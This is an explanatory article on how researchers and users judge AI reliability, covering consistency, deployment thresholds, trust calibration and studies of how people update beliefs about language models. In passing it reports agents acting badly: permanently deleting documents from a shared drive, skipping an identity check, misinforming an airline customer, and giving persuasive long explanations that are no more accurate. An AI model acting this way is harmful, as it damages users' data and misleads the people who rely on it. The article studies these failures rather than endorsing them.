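# How users and researchers judge the reliability of AI systems on real tasks

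## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable?

An AI system is reliable to the extent that people can depend on it to do a task repeatedly, including under slightly different conditions, and to keep its mistakes tolerable. The subject has grown with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take requests in ordinary words and attempt almost anything. Developers also use these models to build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. An agent's mistake can therefore result in a wrongly paid refund or a deleted file. Researchers mostly compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and report the share of tasks each system gets right. That share measures capability, meaning what a system can do at its best or on average. Reliability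 is a separate property, and two systems with the same score can differ greatly in it.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose an airline tests two customer-service agents on refund requests, and each handles 90% of them correctly. One agent is steady: it fails on every request that involves a ticket from a partner airline, which is a tenth of the total, and gets the rest right. The other is erratic, with a 10% chance of failing on any request.

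The airline can prevent the steady agent's 100 errors by sending partner-airline tickets to a human clerk, and the agent handles the other 900 requests correctly. No such rule exists for the erratic agent, so a clerk has to check all 1,000 answers to catch its mistakes. The erratic agent also treats customers with the same request differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a refund agent that approves the same request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, which could ruin the company's reputation and perhaps lead to a lawsuit.

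If the airline runs every request five times, the steady agent succeeds all five times on 90% of requests and fails all five times on the rest. The erratic agent succeeds all five times on only 59% of requests (0.9^5), although it gets almost every request right at least once. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k do. Most benchmarks report a single run per request, which would show no difference between the two agents.

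The steady agent is better for the airline than the erratic one only if someone knows which tenth of tasks it fails on. This is often hard to guess with language models, because they have a "jagged frontier" of ability, failing at some tasks people find easy and succeeding at some they find hard. An advantage of random failure is that a second attempt may well succeed, although this helps only if someone can recognise the right answer.

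Rabanser and colleagues accept that the distinction between accuracy and reliability would not matter for an agent that never fails, since such an agent is automatically consistent. They think this point has almost no practical relevance, because agents remain well short of perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that accuracy is about how often a system fails, while reliability is about the nature of those failures.

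### What engineers mean by the word

Engineers defined reliability long before chatbots existed. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, uses a definition from an international standard, the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". This definition works well for a pump, because its owner knows what counts as a failure, knows roughly what conditions it will face, and can count the hours it runs.

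Rabanser and colleagues argue that each part of the definition is unclear for an agent built on a language model. If an agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check, it is not obvious whether it has failed. Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will encounter, and its surroundings keep changing as databases move and software is updated. The researchers therefore measure several kinds of behaviour separately instead of computing one probability of failure-free operation.

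Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stay closer to the classical idea. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. That evidence may stop being valid when the model, the prompt or a tool changes. They also count a system as behaving reliably when it lacks enough support for a conclusion and abstains or passes the case to a person. The two approaches are compatible, since Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as a first step towards such formal guarantees. The stricter standard helps people reading a sales page see that "90% reliable" is a capability figure if the page doesn't specify the tasks and conditions.

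The behaviours that Rabanser and colleagues measure come from safety engineering. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control judge their systems, and found four concerns in all of them:

- Consistency means giving the same outcome when someone runs the same task again.
- Robustness means keeping performance up when wording, data formats or tools change in ways that should not matter.
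- Predictability means that people can tell beforehand which tasks are likely to fail, above all from the system's own stated confidence.
- Severity of failure is the amount of harm that results when the system does go wrong.

Predictability has two parts that are easily confused, calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A code-reviewing agent that reports 70% confidence in every review and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its scores don't help a programmer choose which reviews to double-check.

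Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a deliberately narrow sense, to mean how severe a system's failures are. Systems with the same average accuracy can differ in severity. The paper imagines two file-management agents that are each right on 80% of tasks. Most offices would probably prefer the one that occasionally misnames a folder to the one that has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

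Increasing one dimension of reliability, such as consistency, does not always make a system more useful. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas each time would be consistent but not very useful.

### How likely must success be?

Whether a system is dependable enough depends on what its errors cost. Let a correct result be worth 1, let an error cost *a*, and let leaving the system unused be worth 0. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, the expected value of using it on a task is

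*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *a*.

This is zero or more when *p*(1 + *a*) is at least *a*, that is, when

*p* ≥ *a* / (1 + *a*).

The right-hand side is the deployment threshold, the lowest probability of success at which using the system is worth the risk of error. If an error does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit, and to 99% if the harm is ninety-nine times the benefit.

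*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) applies this threshold to the probability a person believes, whether or not it is correct. People form that belief through what the paper calls the human generalization function, the rule by which they infer from one observed answer how a system will do on another question. Someone who understands the consequences of using a system but has a mistaken belief about how well it performs will still use it in the wrong places.

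The same rule can also go into the instructions for the model itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9, as above. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2; its formula gives 3.)

Applying the threshold to the airline shows how much money the difference between the two agents is worth. Suppose a right refund decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 9. The erratic agent earns 900 on its successes and loses 900 on its hundred errors, so the airline gains nothing by using it. The steady agent earns 900 and loses nothing, provided a clerk handles the partner tickets. If a wrong decision costs 19 instead, the erratic agent loses the airline 1,000, while the steady agent still earns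 900. The two agents have the same average score, but their value to the airline depends on the probability of success on each kind of task and on whether the user can tell the kinds apart.

The formula assumes that the alternative to using the system is worth nothing, but often a person would have done the job. If the clerk's work is worth 0.5 per request after wages, the system has to beat that, which raises the threshold from 90% to 95% with a penalty of 9 per error. A benchmark also can't supply *a*, because the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out.

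A single figure for *a* also counts minor and disastrous errors equally. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave severity out of their overall reliability score, so that good behaviour 99% of the time doesn't hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. For high-stakes work without supervision, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan would want success rates between 99.9% and 99.999% before they stopped worrying about unpredictable failure. That range is their judgement rather than a measurement. In terms of the threshold, it fits errors that do roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much harm as a success does good.

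### The same system, checked and unchecked

Human review can turn an agent's average loss into a gain without changing the agent. When each error loses 19, the erratic agent loses 1.0 per request on average (0.9 gained, 1.9 lost). If a clerk reviews every answer, which subtracts 0.2 per answer, and catches nine errors in ten, and a caught error counts as zero, the loss from errors falls to 0.19 and the average result becomes a gain of 0.51. The break-even threshold drops from 95% to about 72%.

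Whether a system is reliable enough depends on how it is used. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a human reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, in which the output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, they write, but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They think coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults because programmers can review the suggestions and discard bad ones.

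Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. He relied on that answer and bought a full-fare ticket. The airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

However, review helps only to the extent that the reviewer rejects wrong answers. If the clerk catches only three errors in ten, the erratic agent loses money again, at 0.63 per request including the cost of the clerk's time.

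### Trust and reliance

Trusting an AI system is different from relying on it, which means acting on its output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A person may also have to rely on a system they distrust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes. A survey that asks people how much they trust AI therefore does not show what they do with its answers.

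Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance takes more than a high rate of agreement with the system. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results, but Raees and Papangelis would call that compliance, because the person has not told good advice from bad and will also accept the system's output when it is wrong.

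These ideas come from the study of cockpits, ships and factories. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where managers or designers automate a job without considering how people will then perform. They observed that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which a designer can cause by overlooking how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and also goes off in 1% of normal cases. If one case in a thousand is a fault, about ten in eleven alarms will be false, and operators will learn to ignore them.

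Lee and See give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See proposed matching users' trust to what the machine can do. They called this calibration, crediting Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). Calibration in this sense is a property of the user, unlike the calibration of a system's stated confidence. They also asked for resolution, which means that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, which means that trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than the whole machine. The airline needs specificity to benefit from the steady agent, because it must trust the agent on ordinary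 tickets and distrust it on partner tickets. A pilot can learn an autopilot's modes one by one, but a language model can be given any request and has no list of modes to learn.

Trusting automation less does not always help people catch its failures. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

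### What users report

Unreliability is also AI users' most common complaint, at least in the largest set of interviews on the subject. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports on interviews that a version of Claude, the company's model, held with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week of December 2025. Claude then sorted the answers. Of the respondents, 26.7% raised unreliability, a category that included invented facts, fake citations and the burden of checking, while 22.3% raised jobs and the economy and 21.9% raised loss of human autonomy.

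Unreliability was the most frequent concern, but not necessarily the most deeply felt. Respondents voiced 2.3 concerns each on average, and for many of them unreliability was not the main one. Worry about jobs better predicted how people felt about AI overall. The sample also cannot represent the general public, because it consists of people who had found Claude useful enough to keep using. In addition, the company used its own product to interview respondents and classify their answers.

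A second count included everyone who discussed AI's effect on decisions at any point in the interview, and its results fit the arithmetic of checking fairly well. In this count, 37% said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, while 22% said that AI improves their decisions. Of those who complained of unreliability, 79% had experienced it firsthand. Anthropic examined five such pairs of benefit and harm, and this was the only one in which people mentioned the harm more often. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability themselves, but lawyers were also the profession most likely to report that AI had already helped them make better decisions.

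## How do people infer what an AI can do from what they have seen it do?

People mostly learn what an AI system can do by trying it, and they see only a few of its answers before deciding what else to give it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of first-time users of AI agents, reports that participants judged what the system could do by how its attempts turned out, because the software gave them few clear cues beforehand. They were often unsure what the agent would do in response to a prompt, and the paper calls the resulting hesitation "prompt gambling".

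People can judge human colleagues reasonably well from a small sample of their work, since someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. This works less well with language models because, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out, users can't see at first where the jagged frontier lies between tasks a model can do and tasks it can't.

An AI's abilities can be uneven even within a single concept. If a model defines "metaphor" correctly, people expect it to recognise one too. But *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that anyone who understood it would find easy. Mancoridis and colleagues named this "potemkin understanding" in 2025. For such reasons, *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that developers should aim to make failures detectable and interpretable, as well as less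 frequent.

### How a better model can do worse in use

A benchmark score takes the questions as fixed. Vafa and colleagues start from the fact that in ordinary use people choose the questions, and choose them according to what they believe the model can do. They write *h*(*x*|*f*) for the share of use that goes to question *x* when people are using model *f*, and *t* for whether the answer is right (1) or wrong (0). The model's performance in use is then

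Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

A better model raises *t*. It can also change *h*, by leading people to ask for things it can't do.

In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second also answers every question about multivariable calculus correctly but none about single-variable calculus, an odd gap because students learn single-variable calculus first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. A user who tries the first may correctly conclude that it is only good for arithmetic, and give it only arithmetic questions. The same user sees the second solve a hard calculus problem, concludes that it can do mathematics, and asks it questions on all three topics. With 100 questions on each topic, the first model gets 100 out of 100 right and the second gets 200 out of 300. The better model therefore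 has an error rate of 33% in use, compared with zero for the worse one.

Whether the user is worse off depends on *a*, the harm done by an error. If a right answer is again worth 1, the first model scores 100 and the second scores 200 − 100*a*. The second is still better when *a* is less than 1, but at *a* = 9 it scores −700.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that if one model gets right everything another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, there is some pattern of use under which the better model performs worse. That pattern could be as perverse as giving the better model only the questions it fails, so only evidence about how people use models can show whether this happens in practice.

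People also choose how much of their own effort to add. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who decides how much care to give each project done with AI. A worker who judges the AI correctly gets more done as the AI improves. One who overrates it reduces their own effort too much, so over some range a larger AI system lowers the joint output. One who underrates it still gains from a better AI, but more slowly. Qi and Wang derive these results mathematically, without an experiment.

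### What a single answer changes

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by surveying paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks that cover subjects such as mathematics, literature and law.

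In a pilot with randomly paired questions, respondents usually gave the same estimate before and after seeing an answer. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would shift beliefs, and used its predictions to choose most of the later pairs. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, the trained model could tell them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. People's inferences are therefore fairly predictable, even if they are wrong.

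Errors changed beliefs more often than successes did. For randomly chosen pairs of questions, the fitted model predicts a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, people are unlikely to revise their view of an AI's ability in chemistry after it answers a basic question about colour correctly, but are more likely to if it gets the question wrong.

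This asymmetry could arise even if people judge AI fairly. Suppose someone expects a system to be right 80% of the time, about as firmly as if they had seen it give eight right answers and two wrong ones. Statisticians write this as a Beta(8,2) distribution. One more right answer would raise the estimate to nine out of eleven, or 82%, while one more wrong answer would lower it to eight out of eleven, or 73%. A perfectly rational person with these high expectations would therefore change their estimate about four times as much after an error as after a right answer, and might not bother to report the two-point increase.

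The inferences sometimes misled people. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly, and respondents who saw this became more confident that it could do a sum with brackets, which it got wrong. The model tracked the positions of players swapping places in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. It also correctly identified what Hume took to be the basis of morality, but not which of two acts was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games as a punishment.

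### Does GPT-4 do worse when mistakes are costly?

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models by how well people's beliefs matched the models' answers. Their score gives credit for confidence in answers that turn out right and for doubt about answers that turn out wrong, and it weights the doubt more heavily as the cost of an error rises. Each weighting corresponds to a deployment threshold. These are the scores of four of the eight models, with higher being better:

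| Deployment threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the highest score of the eight models at 50% and the lowest at 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models too widely where mistakes are serious.

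The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4 still leads at a 90% threshold, where an error counts nine times as much as a success. At 99%, the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, based on 500 question pairs per model. The beliefs in the calculation are also BERT's estimates of what people would think, and no one was surveyed about these models by name.

The scoring rule is a bigger problem. At a 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt, on average, that a model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. Alpaca's lead over GPT-4 therefore amounts to a difference of one or two percentage points in people's beliefs. The researchers also divide each model's score by the highest score it could have reached, so at this threshold a model gets almost no credit for making fewer errors, which would matter a great deal to a cautious user. The figures support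 a narrower claim, that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier for people to foresee than those of much weaker models.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the survey with newer ones. Vafa and colleagues expect people's inferences to change as people learn more about what language models can do.

### Mistakes on easy and hard questions

If an AI system fails on something a child could do, people may take this as a worse sign than a failure on something difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain this as projection, in which people think of the system as having a single level of ability and judge how difficult a task is for the system partly by how difficult the task is for humans.

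Some invented numbers show why the kind of mistake then matters. Suppose a strong solver gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while a weak solver gets 80% and 20%. An observer who thinks the two equally likely sees one answer:

| What the observer sees | Chance that the solver is strong |
|---|---|
| Failure on an easy question | 20% |
| Failure on a hard question | 33% |
| Success on an easy question | 54% |
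| Success on a hard question | 75% |

The weak solver fails easy questions four times as often as the strong one but hard questions only twice as often, so failing an easy question is stronger evidence that a solver is weak. This reasoning is sound for people taking a school test, but not for a machine if a question's difficulty for humans doesn't predict its difficulty for the machine.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for human adults, but it failed about as often on the problems people found easiest as on the hardest. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict its results. On average, participants gave it about a 90% chance of answering correctly on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easy problems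 and underestimated it on the hard ones.

After seeing one answer, participants revised their estimates as the theory predicts, although the effect was smaller for failures. The fitted slopes imply that a failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one (0.076 points of belief per point of difficulty), and that a success on a hard problem raised them by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one (0.164).

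A field experiment with a parenting chatbot called Dewey gave similar results outside mathematics. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current and expecting parents real answers that other parents had rated equally useless. Some were understandable mistakes, comparable to answering a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on where in the car to install it. Others were stranger, more like answering the same question by recommending a brand of baby food. The strange mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's performance 80% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones.

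People seem to project more onto AI than their sense of what is difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that GPT-4o, a later model, would make on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what the model chose. The experiment tested predictions about choices, not ability, so it doesn't replicate the mathematics result, but it suggests that the habit is general.

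In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find the same reaction to easy mistakes in what people would pay to use an AI tool, though they had expected to. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The attempts included one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The bidding rules gave them reason to bid what the chance was worth to them.

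| Errors seen in ten attempts | Expected value of use at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More errors led to lower bids, as expected. Bids averaged $0.23 when the errors fell on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they fell on hard ones, which was not a significant difference.

All the bids are below the expected value, and the gap is largest after a single error. The low bids may not reflect underreliance, because participants had to write their own prompts, whereas the demonstration used prompts attributed to someone else. Participants may have doubted their own prompting more than the tool, or bid less because of the effort of writing prompts. The bids fell by 6 cents while the demonstrated value fell by 20, but for the same reason this is a poor measure of how much participants' beliefs changed.

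The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, an easy mistake lowered people's belief in the system by about 5 extra points, which is worth only two and a half cents when the prize is 50 cents. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about five cents, and their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference half that size. Easy mistakes did lower participants' questionnaire ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five easy mistakes than after five hard ones. The most likely explanation is that easy mistakes have a modest effect on beliefs, which may be too weak to change what people do.

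Another difference is that Anthis and colleagues presented the ten diagrams in order of difficulty, so participants who paid attention could learn where the errors fell. They suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of failure as long as it is clear, and point out that people don't mind that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. They propose to test whether randomly scattered errors would put people off more.

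### One ability or many?

People expect an AI system to perform more uniformly than a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the participants estimated how many questions another player had got right. Some participants judged a person, and others judged an AI system that the researchers had matched to human players' accuracy in each topic.

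Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat their own score by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat it by 0.8. Those who got feedback soon revised their estimates, but after 16 sets they still rated the more accurate AI players about 0.6 points above equally good human players.

They also assumed that an AI that was good at one topic would tend to be good at the others. The true correlations between topics were similar for the people and the AI systems, but participants perceived much higher correlations for AI, even after feedback. When a weak AI player did worse than expected in the first round, participants lowered their estimates in all four topics, although they had already underestimated it in mathematics and video games. They learned something about its strengths and weaknesses, but not enough. The AI players were language models from before ChatGPT,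 and the participants were online workers in January 2023, when few people had much experience with such systems.

This seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most answers did not change people's beliefs about performance on other questions. The results may differ because a score on 12 questions provides more evidence than one answer. Dreyfuss and Raux add that people see some abilities as more closely related than others, so an answer in mathematics affects their beliefs about performance in physics but not in literature.

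People who believe an AI has one general ability will tend to use it for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with mathematics problems. The AI solved 66% of both the problems people find easy and those they find hard, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. Participants made 60 decisions with feedback before settling on a policy. When the AI had a name and a chatty, humanlike presentation, 34% of participants gave it every problem, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

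People also carry beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people three tasks with the same AI assistant: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant completed ten trials per task, 7,200 in all. In every trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

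People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. Two people who finished the first task with estimates of 85% and 35% would therefore start the second 15 to 20 points apart. Biswas and colleagues compare this with a rational user who resets completely between unrelated tasks. That standard is severe, because some carry-over is reasonable if a model that is good at one thing is somewhat more likely to be good at another. In this experiment, carry-over was misleading because someone impressed by the picture questions would expect too much of the grammar checker.

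People can also carry expectations over from one AI system to another. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) describes students who used Gemini, Google's model, inside a programming tool and assumed that it could see and do what more capable assistants could. They realised that they had to think about this assistant differently only after more than five failures.

### How quickly people learn

Biswas and colleagues found that, within each task, people changed their minds in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. The rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should shift a belief of a given strength. To measure how strongly participants held their beliefs, the researchers asked them what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. They then compared each participant's actual revisions with those that followed from the rule.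 The revisions were 52% of the prescribed size in the main analysis and between 47% and 49% in the alternative ones.

Suppose the person with the Beta(8,2) belief, who expects 80% success, sees the system get only three of the next ten answers right. Bayes' rule adds these to the imagined record, which becomes 11 right out of 20, so the estimate falls to 55%. Someone who starts with the same belief but revises it only 52% as far ends at 67%. If an error does one and a half times as much harm as a success does good, the deployment threshold is 60%, so the first person stops using the system and the second carries on. Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they let it answer, so revising too little would affect behaviour.

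Before seeing any evidence, people already differ in how capable they expect an AI to be, and these first estimates matter more when people learn slowly. Each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a first estimate about 8 points higher. People who scored higher on AI literacy also started out more optimistic.

Some of the shortfall may come from the method. Answers to hypothetical questions are a noisy measure of how firmly someone holds a belief, and this kind of noise tends to make people look less responsive than they are. Only 3,430 revisions passed the strictest quality checks. The study also made learning easier in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer every time. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never find out that it was wrong, and so can't learn from the error.

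### Aversion and appreciation

Slow learning seems to contradict an older finding that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency "algorithm aversion" in 2015. As Anthis and colleagues summarise it, people stop using fairly simple tools after even minor errors, and judge the tool more harshly than they would a human adviser. Biswas and colleagues describe the loss of trust as greater than Bayes' rule would justify.

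Part of the contradiction disappears once beliefs are separated from decisions, because a small change in belief can reverse a decision if it crosses a threshold. If an error does three times as much harm as a success does good, the tool is worth using only when its expected success rate is above 75%. The person who expects 80% success drops to 73% after one error, which is enough reason to stop. An observer would see someone give up on a good tool after a single mistake, although the person updated their belief correctly. This can't explain why people forgive a human adviser for the same error, unless they expected less of the human, as they did in the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues.

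Later work suggests that aversion is less general than it first seemed. Several studies, including one by Logg and colleagues in 2019, found "algorithm appreciation", a tendency to prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. According to Anthis and colleagues, reliance depends on whether people see the task as objective or subjective, whether they can override the result, and whether they have been told the algorithm is a novice or an expert. Qi and Wang cite examples of both tendencies. Retail managers did not always follow pricing advice that would have raised revenue, and wrong AI output led radiologists away from correct diagnoses.

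Most of this research used tools that gave one recommendation at a time, such as a forecast or a choice between two options. Anthis and colleagues think it is unclear how far the results apply to systems that write documents or code. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could explain some of the conflicting findings, because it makes people too optimistic about tasks that are easy for humans and too pessimistic after a strange mistake. The same person could then show appreciation at one time and aversion at another, depending on which answers they saw.

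## What makes a single AI answer seem trustworthy?

People who ask an AI system about an unfamiliar subject often can't check the answer, so they may judge it by cues such as its length, fluency, friendly tone, cited sources and expressions of doubt. A cue is useful only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and cites a source in 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 42 right ones and 6 wrong ones would cite a source, so an answer with a source is right 87.5% of the time. If sources were equally common in right and wrong answers, an answer with a source would be right 70% of the time, the same as one without.

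### Explanations and their length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice exam questions, they used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, models from 2022 and 2023, and recorded the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they used GPT-4o mini, from 2024, asked it whether its answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true".

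The researchers then showed 122 people the questions with the models' answers and explanations. Each person estimated the chance that each of 40 answers was right. In the table below, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment, described later.

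| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error (points) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 10.4 | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | People's, usual explanation | 26.4 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | People's, matched wording | 15.0 | 69% |
| PaLM 2 | The model's | 15.4 | 75% |
| PaLM 2 | People's, usual explanation | 29.1 | 60% |
| PaLM 2 | People's, matched wording | 22.5 | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | The model's | 14.1 | 78% |
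| GPT-4o mini | People's, usual explanation | 16.5 | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | People's, matched wording | 11.1 | 69% |

When given the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at it than those who didn't.

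The calibration results are more mixed. People greatly overestimated GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but their calibration error for GPT-4o mini was close to the model's own. The researchers had chosen questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made some sets harder than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident in it. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which scored about 50% on both the full set of exam questions and the selected ones.

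In the second experiment, another 179 people saw answers with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. The same questions and answers appeared at every length, so length carried no information about correctness. The experiment therefore can't show whether longer answers are more often right in ordinary use, but it does show that people find them more convincing even when they are no more likely to be right.

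Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to this problem. Developers adjust models towards the answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer detailed explanations.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Participants relied more on Theta's answers when they came with explanations, whether those answers were right or wrong.

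### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the model sounded. Each answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the probability the model had assigned to the answer. People were more confident in answers that began with a surer phrase.

The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the phrase fit the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" ratings when the probability was 65% or lower and "sure" ratings when it was above 75%. The simulated matching closed between a third and two thirds of the gap between people's discrimination and the models'. It also reduced people's calibration error for all three models.

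These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's discrimination was 65% and their calibration error was 20 points, still better than with the usual explanations. But no participant used a model that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. The experiment can't show whether people would come to rely on such wording over time or start to ignore it.

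With matched wording, people judged the models more accurately, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A non-expert can't work out the right answer just from a warning that the model's answer is doubtful. Such a warning is more useful to someone who can leave the question open or ask an expert.

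### Giving up "I don't know"

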